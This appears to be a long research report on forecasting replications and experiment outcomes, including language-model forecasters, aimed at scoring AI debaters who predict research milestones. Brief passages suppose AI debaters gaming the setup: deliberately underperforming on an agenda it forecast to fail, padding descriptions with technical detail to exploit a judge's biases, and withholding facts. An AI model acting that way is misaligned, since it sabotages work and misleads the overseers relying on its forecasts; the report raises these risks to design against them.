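The overall gap between 73% and 66% could easily be due to chance. Market prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.581 and average survey answers at 0.564, so the two methods captured much the same information. But the markets had a significantly smaller average error, because their prices were further from 50% than the survey averages.

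*Forecasting Replications with Prediction Markets and Surveys* (Gordon, Viganola and Pfeiffer, 2019), an earlier analysis of the same 103 findings, gives Brier scores of 0.192 for the markets and 0.205 for the surveys, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. A forecaster who put 74% on one side of every question and was right 74% of the time would also score 0.192, which shows real skill but leaves a lot of uncertainty about any single finding.

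The traders were also too optimistic. The average price implied that 63% of the findings would replicate, and 49% did. Traders predicted failure for 31 findings, 28 of which failed to replicate, and success for 72, only 47 of which replicated. Some of the 25 unexpected failures may have been due to the replications themselves, since, as Gordon and colleagues note, two of the projects had limited power to detect effects smaller than the original ones. A laboratory should still expect at least as much optimism from a debater whose job is to promote an agenda. If the optimism is consistent, the laboratory can lower the forecasts by a fixed amount before using them.

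Some survey participants were much more useful than others. In the 2019 analysis, the average answer from the quarter of participants whose answers varied most between findings was right 76% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.181, better than the market. Someone who gives nearly every study 60% has probably not found a way to tell them apart. However, the analysts tested this pattern on the same data in which they noticed it. In the 2021 paper, a related method that gave more weight to people with more varied answers still had a larger average error than the market.

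On average, 65% of the improvement in the markets' accuracy came in the first hour of trading. If traders already have most of the useful information when the market opens, a simple survey may be good enough for a laboratory that can't afford to run a market.

A newer test had weaker results. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) ran markets and a survey on classic, widely cited findings about social behaviour and decision-making. Market prices implied that 70% would replicate, but 57% did. The correlation between prices and outcomes was 0.43 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.69). The market and the survey each predicted 18 of the 28 outcomes correctly, compared with 16 for predicting success every time. The Brier score was 0.22 for the market and 0.24 for the survey.

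The results also varied a lot between rounds. Chandrashekar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.08 for the 12 studies in their first round and 0.56 for the 16 in their second. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* calculates that the 2015 markets were right 91% of the time in the first round and 53% in the second. With so few questions in a round, a method's score can depend heavily on luck and the choice of studies. A laboratory that scored its debaters on 15 milestones a year would face the same problem.

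### DARPA's SCORE program

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, wanted forecasts like these for thousands of papers. In 2019 it started Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), a program to give each research claim a confidence score for how likely it was to hold up in an independent replication. According to Social Science Space's *Using Prediction Markets to Forecast Replication Across Fields* (2020), the scores were meant to help DARPA pick winners for funding and application, a goal similar to that of a laboratory choosing between agendas.

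Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes how 865 researchers divided the work. The Center, a nonprofit that promotes openness in research, coordinated the replications and sampled claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, in fields from criminology to marketing. Two teams collected human forecasts. Replication Markets, led by Charles Twardy at the company Amentum, used surveys and prediction markets, while repliCATS, led by Fiona Fidler at the University of Melbourne, used group discussion. Three more teams, at Pennsylvania State University, the University of Southern California and the company TwoSix Technologies, built automated systems.

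*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026), published in *Nature* in April 2026, reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. The replications found a statistically significant effect matching the original pattern for 151 claims, or 55.1%. Some papers contributed several claims, and counting each paper equally lowers the rate to 49.3%. Other definitions of success would give quite different rates. Where effect sizes could be compared, the median effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Small samples are unlikely to explain most of the failures, because the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the original paper.

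These 164 papers are not a random sample of the 3,900. The Center selected papers at random, but replications went ahead only when a team had the money, equipment and interest. Psychology made up 24% of the original papers and 35% of the completed replications. Forecasts of research milestones would have a similar bias if people checked only the milestones that were cheapest to check.

SCORE also tested published findings without collecting new data. For 143 papers, researchers repeated the original analysis on the original data or a reconstruction of it, and got at least approximately the same result for 74%. For another 100 papers, at least five independent analysts each chose their own reasonable method of analysis. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, but only 34% of the reanalyses came within a narrow margin of the original result. The measures of credibility were only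 weakly related to one another, so a laboratory that wants to know whether an agenda's early results are solid would need to ask about more than one of them.

### Markets compared with group discussion

In repliCATS, small groups worked through what the team calls the IDEA protocol: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), a smaller study within SCORE, explains the steps. Each participant:

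1. reads the paper and the claim;
2. privately gives a lowest plausible probability, a highest plausible probability and a best estimate, with reasons;
3. sees the estimates and reasons of the rest of the group, and discusses them;
4. privately gives a second set of estimates, which a formula combines into one forecast.

The discussion resembles a debate that nobody has to win. Participants can change their minds without penalty, and they make their second estimates privately, which makes it harder for a dominant speaker to force agreement.

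The two human teams produced forecasts for 3,000 papers. Most of the claims would never be replicated, so Replication Markets needed a way to reward survey answers without replication results. For the final comparison, *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) checked the forecasts against 37 independent replications with high statistical power.

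| | Replication Markets | repliCATS |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Surveys and trading | Structured group discussion |
| Median AUC (range) | 0.76 (0.72 to 0.82) | 0.76 (0.68 to 0.81) |
| Median share correct (range) | 73% (68% to 76%) | 68% (59% to 78%) |

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well forecasts rank the claims. It is the probability that a randomly chosen claim that replicated had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen claim that did not. Random guesses give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If 18 of the 37 claims had replicated and 19 had not, there would be 18 × 19 = 342 pairs containing one claim of each kind, and an AUC of 0.76 would mean that the forecasts ranked about 260 of them correctly.

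A forecaster can rank claims well and still assign them bad probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to every claim that replicates and 80% to every claim that doesn't. The AUC is a perfect 1, but if half of the claims replicate, the Brier score is about 0.33, which is worse than answering 50% throughout. A laboratory that has already decided to fund one of two agendas might need only the ranking, but it also needs accurate probabilities to decide whether either agenda is worth a year of work.

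Thirty-seven cases are enough to show that the forecasts beat chance, but too few to show which method is better. If about half of the claims replicated, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.92 for the AUC of 0.76, and random guessing would score 0.5. The difference between 73% and 68% is about two claims out of 37, and the interval around 73% alone runs from about 57% to 85%. Researchers would need hundreds of replications to detect a true five-point difference. Nobody has checked the forecasts for the other 2,963 papers, and the results for the 37 apply to them only if the 37 resemble the rest.

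The Center's announcement gives success rates of 76% and 78% for the two human methods. Those are each team's best results, and the medians are a better guide to what a new user should expect.

The COVID-19 study also tested whether experience improved forecasts. Participants forecast whether claims from early papers about the pandemic would replicate, and researchers completed 29 high-powered replications. Groups with experience in evaluating social science classified 61% of the claims correctly, compared with 69% for groups of beginners. Nineteen of the 29 claims replicated, so predicting success for every claim would have been right 66% of the time. Forecasts correlated weakly with outcomes in both groups, and neither correlation was statistically significant. The claims were hard to judge because the subject was new and the papers had not yet been peer reviewed. Debates over research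 agendas will often concern work at a similarly early stage.

### Automated forecasts

Before SCORE reported its results, a 2019 study gave reason to expect that machines could match the markets. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues trained statistical models on data from four replication projects. In cross-validation, which tests a model on cases left out of its training, the models were right 70% of the time and had an AUC of 0.77.

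SCORE's three systems did much worse. They used several techniques, including simulated markets with software traders and models of the structure of a paper's argument. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the systems could not distinguish claims that replicated from those that did not. The teams had designed the systems to predict human experts' assessments, and the systems did reproduce the general spread of those assessments to a modest degree. A debater trained to please a judge could similarly learn to give opinions that look like an expert's without being able to tell which results will hold up.

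In 2025 the Center for Open Science ran a public competition called the Predicting Replicability Challenge. Teams received data from past replications and could use language models or any other automated method to estimate the probability that each new claim would replicate. The Center then compared each team's best set of forecasts with the outcomes.

| | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|
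| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Gap in replication rate between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths of claims | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

For round two, the teams could train on the outcomes of round one, and the improvement was dramatic. About 78% of the claims they rated highest replicated, compared with 33% of those they rated lowest. Round three was less impressive, and the Center traces the decline by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

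Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens. If the rate is r, uncertainty equals r × (1 − r), which was almost the same in all three rounds. Calibration error measures the gap between the stated probabilities and the actual rates, so it rises if only 60% of the claims rated at 80% replicate. Discrimination, which statisticians usually call resolution, measures how well the forecasts separate claims that replicate from claims that don't.

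Discrimination fell a little in round three, but calibration seems to have worsened more. One possible reason is that the teams had learned to expect a replication rate of around 55%, but the actual rate was 46%. This cannot be the whole explanation, because raising a set of well-calibrated forecasts by ten points adds only 0.01 to the Brier score. That might move a team from 0.245 to 0.255, but several teams scored much worse. The source of the claims had also changed, from SCORE to a separate project on health behaviour. Methods that worked on one set of papers may have worked less well on another, although 41 claims are too few to be sure.

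The comparison slightly favors the teams, because the Center for Open Science used each team's best set of forecasts, and nobody could have known in advance which set that would be. The Center says automated forecasts would have to score below 0.20 consistently to be a viable way to evaluate research. The human markets scored 0.192 on the pooled 103 findings, just below that threshold.

Combining human traders with software agents has not clearly solved the problem. In a 2023 experiment reported in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026), 97 researchers traded on 30 SCORE claims. In the hybrid markets, they traded alongside software agents trained on 402 past replications. Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that, with a few exceptions, the hybrid markets matched or beat markets with only software agents. The hybrid markets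 had the lowest average error in sociology and political science, while markets with only human traders did best in psychology.

The final prices are less encouraging. On the 15 claims that had all three kinds of market, the human markets predicted the outcome correctly for nine, the software-only markets for eight and the hybrids for seven. Their Brier scores were about 0.244, 0.262 and 0.258, all close to the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would get. Across all 30 claims, the software-only price never fell below 61 cents, so those markets predicted that every claim would replicate, and 17 did.

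### Could a simple rule do as well?

Sceptics point out that a reader can often guess whether a finding will replicate from its original p-value. In the pooled data, findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated about 74% of the time, and the rest replicated 28% of the time. According to Replication Index, a rule based on this cutoff classifies 74 of the 103 findings correctly, one fewer than the markets. The rule costs nothing, and anyone can apply it to thousands of papers in an afternoon. It also avoids the traders' optimism, since it predicts 49 successes, close to the actual total of about 50, while the market prices implied 72.

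Yet traders knew things that the p-values do not capture, though they also failed to make full use of the p-values available to them. Replication Index's own analysis finds that prices and p-values each help to predict the outcome even after accounting for the other. Gordon and colleagues also found in 2019 that prices predicted outcomes better than p-values did, and that the two together did better still. When the rule predicts failure, it is right 72% of the time, compared with 90% for the markets, but its predictions of success are slightly more reliable than theirs.

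Replication Index argues that anyone who needs to rely on a finding still has to run the replication, because the markets and the rule are wrong about 30% of the time or more when they predict success. Chandrashekar and colleagues likewise treat forecasts as a complement to replications, not a substitute. Dreber and colleagues had hoped to cut costs by having traders bet on many studies and replicating only a random few. They also suggested using the prices to choose which studies to replicate, though this makes it harder to reward traders fairly.

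Research agendas don't have p-values, but simple rules can still forecast their milestones. A laboratory could look up how often its past projects met their deadlines and use that frequency as the probability for every new milestone. If two debaters argue for a day and their forecasts score no better than this rule, the laboratory has learned nothing about the milestones from the debate. It should score the rule alongside the debaters from the start.

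### From finished results to research agendas

Forecasters in a replication market begin with a great deal of evidence. They can read the completed study, see the effect it reported, check its sample size and look at the plan for the replication. They also know that about half of similar findings have replicated. In the interpretability example, the debaters would have to forecast work that nobody has started and whose methods may change halfway through the year. They would have no record of several hundred similar projects to consult.

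A replication also tests only whether a result is true. A true result can lead to no further progress, and a research agenda can succeed even though its first published finding was wrong. DARPA wanted help picking research that would succeed, but SCORE tested whether claims would hold up, not whether funding the research behind them would be worthwhile.

Dreber and colleagues barred traders from betting on replications they worked on, so traders could not affect the outcomes of their bets either. A laboratory might not keep forecasting and research separate. If an AI system forecasts a milestone and later helps with the research, it could improve its score by working less hard on the agenda it expected to fail.

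Replication forecasts could be useful for a smaller part of the debate. For example, both debaters could forecast whether an independent team would get the same result as Cammarata's audits in a second model. This is close to a replication question, and a laboratory could get the answer in weeks. The laboratory could score both debaters on several such questions before deciding how much to trust their forecasts about the coming year.

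Experts have done worse when forecasting something other than a straightforward replication. The COVID-19 study describes an earlier project in which experts forecast the results of 22 tests from another DARPA program. The tests examined whether established theories would apply in a new setting, which is closer to what researchers pursuing an agenda have to find out. Forecasts from surveys and from prediction markets were each right 50% of the time.

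## Predicting experiments that have not been run

Several groups have tested whether people or language models can forecast the outcomes of experiments that, unlike replications, have no earlier result to draw on. Most of the tests concern AI research, where an experiment may take only hours and produces a clear score.

### Ratings before and after the work

A laboratory could ask experts for their opinion of an idea instead of a forecast. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well such opinions hold up after someone carries out the idea. They started with ideas that reviewers had rated in an earlier study, some written by human experts and the rest by an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas proposed new ways of prompting language models, for purposes such as reducing bias or factual errors.

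Forty-three researchers named their preferred topics, and each received a random idea on one of them without learning whether a human or an AI had written it. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got an AI idea. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the core method. On average they spent 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. A new group of 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, then scored the finished projects from 1 to 10.

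| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas started with higher ratings than the human ideas on all four measures but finished with lower ones. The final difference was not statistically significant, since there were only 43 projects, but the AI ideas' ratings fell significantly more on every measure.

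The early reviewers often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would deserve acceptance at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but that success was "pretty hard to predict". The later reviewers could see the results, and also noticed problems such as missing comparisons and high computing costs. To save time and money, the researchers used automatic scoring in place of the human-rater studies planned for six of the AI ideas. This change explains little of the fall, because the result holds without those six ideas.

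In most cases, early ratings of the proposals also correlated only weakly with later ratings of the completed projects, and for AI ideas the early and later excitement ratings were negatively correlated. Like the early reviewers, the judge in an agenda debate rates proposals before the work is done, and those proposals come from AI systems rewarded for making them attractive.

### Choosing between two untested ideas

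Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked for predictions instead of ratings. The forecaster sees a research goal and descriptions of two ideas, and predicts which idea will do better on a set of benchmarks (standard tests with numerical scores). For example, the ideas might be two ways of tricking a model into producing harmful text, and the better one succeeds more often.

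The team took ideas and results from papers at major AI conferences. It paired two ideas only if the same paper had tested both, because results from different papers may reflect different experimental settings. The idea that did better on more benchmarks was labeled the winner. The team dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks, which left 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the original papers in four rounds, over which the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%.

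The forecasting system combined OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which the team fine-tuned (trained further) on the 6,000 pairs, with a search agent that found and summarised relevant earlier papers.

For comparison, 25 researchers in natural language processing judged 45 pairs from the test set. Five people with experience of the topic judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Picking the best expert on each topic after seeing the answers raised the human score to 60%. With only 45 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the system's accuracy runs from about 50% to 77%, so its lead over the experts could be largely due to chance. The result does suggest that experience in a field is a poor guide to which of two new methods will perform better.

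The system scored 77% on the full test set. Models without the extra training, including OpenAI's o3, stayed near 50% even with the same search agent, which Wen and colleagues call no better than guessing. That 50% is hard to interpret because they asked each question twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and gave credit only if the model chose the right idea both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%. A score near 50% can therefore come from consistent guesses with no skill, or from some skill combined with inconsistent answers.

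The hardest test used unpublished ideas from the earlier study that Si and colleagues had built on. Expert researchers had since implemented these ideas. The team paired each one with the standard method it was meant to improve on, giving 33 pairs without a tie. The system was right on 21 of them, or 63.6%. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

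### Leaks and shortcuts

A model that has read a paper can report its results without predicting anything. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues made sure at least one idea in every test pair appeared after 1 June 2024, when GPT-4.1's knowledge ends. The search agent could retrieve only papers from before then, and the idea descriptions left out all results.

A model could also succeed by relying on superficial cues. Picking whichever idea sounds newer would often work, because papers usually report that their new method beat the older ones. The team removed dates from the descriptions and found that the system was about equally accurate whether the newer idea had won or lost. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't lower its accuracy much either.

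The team then had a language model suggest other cues that the system might be using, and kept 289 that it could test. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when a cue pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser. So the system probably relies on such cues to some extent, but it also uses other information. Its biases included favouring ideas that sounded more complex or more specialised. If the judge in an agenda debate consulted a system like this, a debater could exploit both biases by describing its own agenda in more technical detail.

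These safeguards don't address bias in the papers. Researchers may spend weeks tuning their own method and only an afternoon tuning the one they compare it with. The label then reflects which idea the authors got to work better, and a laboratory with no favourite might get a different result.

### Predictions without good reasons

The 77% system gives an answer without an explanation. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, accuracy fell to 48%, probably because it learned from its own reasoning, which was often unsound. This is a problem for debate, where the judge is supposed to learn from the debaters' arguments.

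Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) had more success in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from PapersWithCode, a site that ranked methods by their benchmark scores, and compared each pair on a single benchmark. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was right on 77.1% of the test pairs after fine-tuning, while GPT-5 was right on 61.1% without it. A model again had to choose the correct idea in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score about 25%.

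The team then used reinforcement learning to reward versions of the model that reasoned first and answered correctly. The best of these scored between 71% and 73%, but their reasoning was often poor. One version repeated the same three or four sentences before each answer. Another gave "more recent" as a reason for choosing an idea, although the descriptions contained no dates. A version first trained on examples of reasoning scored 71.35% and kept producing coherent explanations, but nobody knows whether those explanations led the model to its answers.

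In an agenda debate, scoring each forecast would partly make up for unconvincing arguments, because a judge can give weight to a debater's probabilities if its earlier ones were accurate. But the judge would need the debater's record on similar questions, because this skill transfers poorly to other kinds of question. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, most of the reasoning versions and the directly trained model scored between 41% and 49%, and GPT-5 scored 46%. On the test set from Wen and colleagues, the best version scored 67.5%, compared with 77% for the system trained for it. The main test was also easier than real forecasting, because the training and test ideas came from the same years.

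### What newer models can do without special training

The strongest models of late 2026 no longer need fine-tuning to beat guesswork. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 288 ideas for improving or worsening solutions to eight machine-learning competition tasks, such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. An AI model proposed each change, programmed it and measured the new score. The five models then predicted the new score from the task, the existing program and its score, the idea and the changed code.

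The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time, and the weakest, Kimi K3, did so 69% of the time. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning that they accounted for about half of the variation in the actual results. Under a simple statistical model, a laboratory that tested the idea with the highest forecast would get, on average, 70% (√0.49) of the gain from the best available idea.

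These figures probably overstate how well the models can predict. The team asked for half of the ideas to be ones that would make the score worse, and it is easier to tell a harmful change from a helpful one than to tell two serious proposals apart. The models also underestimated large changes. When a score moved by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted a move of about 1.2. A laboratory could correct for this underestimation once it had seen enough results.

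A model's accuracy on one task was a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for detecting toxic comments and 0.39 for dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. The three models that had written the ideas were no more optimistic about their own than about each other's, which is more reassuring for debate. But nobody had rewarded these models for winning an argument, as a laboratory would reward a debater.

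Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, ran a similar test on 1,173 experiments from four AI research tasks. Each model saw the experiments that a researcher had already tried, with their scores, and predicted the next score. Predicting that the next score would equal the last one gave an error of 0.61 on their scale. Repeating the same experiment with different random settings showed that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21. Models had closed about half of the gap between these two errors, and if the trend continues they will close 90% of it by late 2030. The minimum error matters for milestones with a strict threshold. If a team needs 475 neurons to pass and its method usually passes about 475, research knowledge won't make the forecast much better than a coin toss.

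### Learning from past experiments

The largest improvement so far has come from giving models the results of earlier experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 records of experiments in nine research environments, each with a starting model, its data, a computing budget and a way of measuring success. One environment involved training a small language model from scratch, and another involved making a finished model run faster. The experiments used almost 172,000 hours of computing on H100 chips.

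The team uses "research world model" to mean a model that predicts what a change would do in a given environment. They used Claude Opus 5 without further training. Given a description of the environment and the proposed change, it predicted the gain. In one condition, it relied only on its general knowledge. In another, the prompt also included records and results of past experiments in the same environment.

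The team scored the predictions with the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. Rank n experiments by predicted gain and again by actual gain, and let d be the difference between an experiment's two ranks. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose a model ranks five experiments from 1 to 5, and their actual ranks turn out to be 2, 4, 1, 3 and 5. The squared differences are 1, 4, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. If the actual ranks were 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4, the sum would be 4 and ρ would be 0.8.

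Those two examples are close to the averages without and with past records.

| Environment | Past records | Experiments to predict | Spearman without records | Spearman with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model | 320 | 160 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Training a diffusion language model | 536 | 125 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Teaching a model mathematics | 180 | 100 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning for programming | 34 | 115 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
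| Making a model run faster | 457 | 98 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Average | | | 0.506 | 0.774 |

Better rankings led to better choices. When the model had to pick three experiments out of 16, it lost 58% less gain on average from missing the best one if it had the records.

Records mattered more than the choice of model. In the first environment, the team compared 13 language models, and the weakest one with records (0.64) did slightly better than the strongest one without them (0.62). Letting Claude Opus 5 reason for longer raised its score only from 0.61 to 0.65. Even ridge regression, a standard statistical method, beat the language model without records when given the same records, averaging about 0.60 across the five environments. A laboratory should therefore give both debaters its full experimental records, including the failures. If only one debater had them, the forecast scores would mostly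 reflect who had better information.

Records from elsewhere helped less. Seeing only experiments from four other environments raised the model's average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. Such records can also lead to wrong predictions. In one environment, the starting recipe already used Muon, a method for adjusting a network during training. Variants of Muon had mostly helped elsewhere, so a formula that copied the results of similar experiments predicted a gain of 0.018 from a change that caused a loss of 0.036. Claude Opus 5 had predicted a loss of 0.035 without seeing any records, presumably because it took the starting recipe into account.

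All of the environments in this transfer test involved training the same general type of language model. In the interpretability example, the translation debater might have a few dozen comparable experiments from earlier versions of its tool, and it may not learn much about reading language models' internal activity from records of training them.

### Forecasts of social science experiments

Social scientists already collect forecasts of unfinished experiments. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts how much effort people would put into a simple task under 15 incentives. The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones, and an expert's rank and field did not predict their accuracy.

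That study covered a single experiment. To gather forecasts for many more, economists set up the Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers post a study before its results are known and invite others to predict them. Policymakers often rely on expert forecasts, but nobody had been storing them in one place (BITSS, *Forecasting Social Science Results*). In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024, which had attracted 53,298 forecasts. Of these projects, 66 had results.

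Forecasters expected larger effects than the experiments found, but their average forecast predicted the actual effect well. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the study's field did not help. More confident people were less accurate, which fits the poor record of self-rated experts in the replication surveys. A judge would do better to look at a debater's past accuracy than at their confidence, because people who did well on one study tended to do well on others.

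Language models can match human forecasters at predicting experimental results. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond to each version of a survey experiment. The forecast was the difference between the simulated groups' responses. Across 476 effects from 70 experiments, the forecasts correlated at 0.85 with the actual effects and were at least as good as human forecasts.

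Experiments outside surveys can be harder to predict. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 economics experiments in real-world settings, with lower accuracy on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. Past results help with prediction, as they do in AI research. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on responses from 210 experiments. Its predictions for studies it had not seen matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than those of the same model without this training.

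Language models are unusually well suited to predicting the results of survey experiments, because they were trained on a huge amount of text by people like the participants, and the researchers have already written every word the participants will see. Few research agendas have either advantage.

### Forecasts after discussion

The proposal assumes that arguing about probabilities is worth the time. Two recent studies tested whether language models forecast better after exchanging views, but neither used adversarial debate or questions about research.

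In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) tested three models on 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus forecasting tournament. The models made separate forecasts, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and then updated their own. The researchers measured accuracy by log loss, on which lower scores are better.

For a group made up of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all with the same background information, average log loss fell from 0.501 to 0.481. This means the typical probability they gave to the actual outcome rose from about 61% to 62%. The improvement was statistically significant but very small. For a group of three copies of one model, log loss rose slightly, though not significantly.

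Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, had three small models from different companies discuss the 2026 football World Cup in short messages until they agreed on a forecast. All 44 questions were about games or groups that had not yet been decided. The combined agreed forecasts were more accurate than the average of the models' separate forecasts on 31 of the 44. Their accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of prices on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, even though the models had no news about injuries or form.

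Google's model did better alone than the group. But nobody could have known beforehand which model to trust, since Google's had been the weakest of the three at judging research papers and detecting sabotage. The team also tried groups of identical models on two other tasks, estimating quantities and judging papers, and discussion again didn't help.

Debate training often uses one model for both sides, as Kenton and colleagues did with their solver and critic. For forecasts, a laboratory may do better with debaters from different model families. However, the identical models in these experiments were trying to agree, and copies that have to defend opposite agendas might look harder for evidence against each other. Competing debaters could also withhold facts that cooperating models would share. A laboratory could test this most simply by recording each debater's probabilities before and after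 the debate and scoring both sets.

### From one experiment to an agenda

In nearly all of these tests, someone had already written down the method and the way of measuring its success. Question 4 in the interpretability example, which compares single-neuron detectors with trained classifiers, comes close to this because both methods already exist. A model that can compare two written ideas might well make a useful prediction about it.

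The answer to question 3, about describing 95% of a large model's neurons, may depend on a method that nobody has thought of yet. If the team's first method fails in March, the team will try something else in April.

The number of attempts can matter as much as the quality of each one. Suppose every method the team might try has a 10% chance of reaching the milestone, independently of the others. With three attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. With ten attempts, it is 65%. A forecaster who judges each method perfectly could still be far off by misjudging how many the team would try in a year. The attempts may also face the same obstacle, such as neurons having too many functions for a short description, in which case ten attempts are little more likely to succeed than one.

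Research ideas also change as results come in. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) traced eight AI research projects and found that a specific result or paper led to the decisive change in each. It also compared ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. In 10 of 26 pairs, a judge who saw only the text preferred the untested version. Si and colleagues forbade changes to the core method so that they could compare the original ideas fairly. A team pursuing an agenda can abandon its original idea, so an unfavorable forecast for the first experiment doesn't rule out success by the deadline.

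The most capable models still get their best results on problems that somebody else has chosen. In the main experiment of Jaffe and Sherburn, Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments well enough to match the best human expert's score with less than half the computing time. But the tasks had quick, reliable scores, and the experiment did not measure whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. When the team hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks.

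They also classified 540 of the models' final solutions by originality. Most adjusted or combined published methods, and none contained a major component new to the literature. The human experts' solutions didn't either, so 40 hours of computing on one chip may be too little for invention. A year-long agenda leaves more room for it, and a debater forecasting question 3 would have to put a probability on an invention it can't yet describe.

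## Turning probabilities into rewards for debaters

A debater that can only guess at question 3 still has to state a number, and training will push it towards the number with the highest expected reward. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, that number is the debater's honest estimate, as long as the laboratory rewards each debater for its own forecasts. This can change if the laboratory rewards only the better of two debaters.

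### Why honesty earns the best expected score

Suppose a debater believes that a milestone has probability q and reports p. If the milestone happens, the debater's Brier score is (1 − p)², and if not, it is p². The expected score is therefore:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the term (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. Since lower scores are better, the debater does best by reporting q. Misreporting by 10 percentage points raises the average score by 0.01, and misreporting by 30 raises it by 0.09.

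The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Its expected value is q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is also highest when p equals q. The two scores penalize confident mistakes differently.

| Probability given to an event that happens | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
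| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | Unlimited |

The logarithmic score gives a debater an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to a milestone that is later reached. That may suit a laboratory that would stake a year's budget on such a forecast, but training can't use an infinite penalty. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, dealt with this by treating any forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%. A small drawback is that a debater then loses nothing extra by rounding a probability below 0.1% down to zero.

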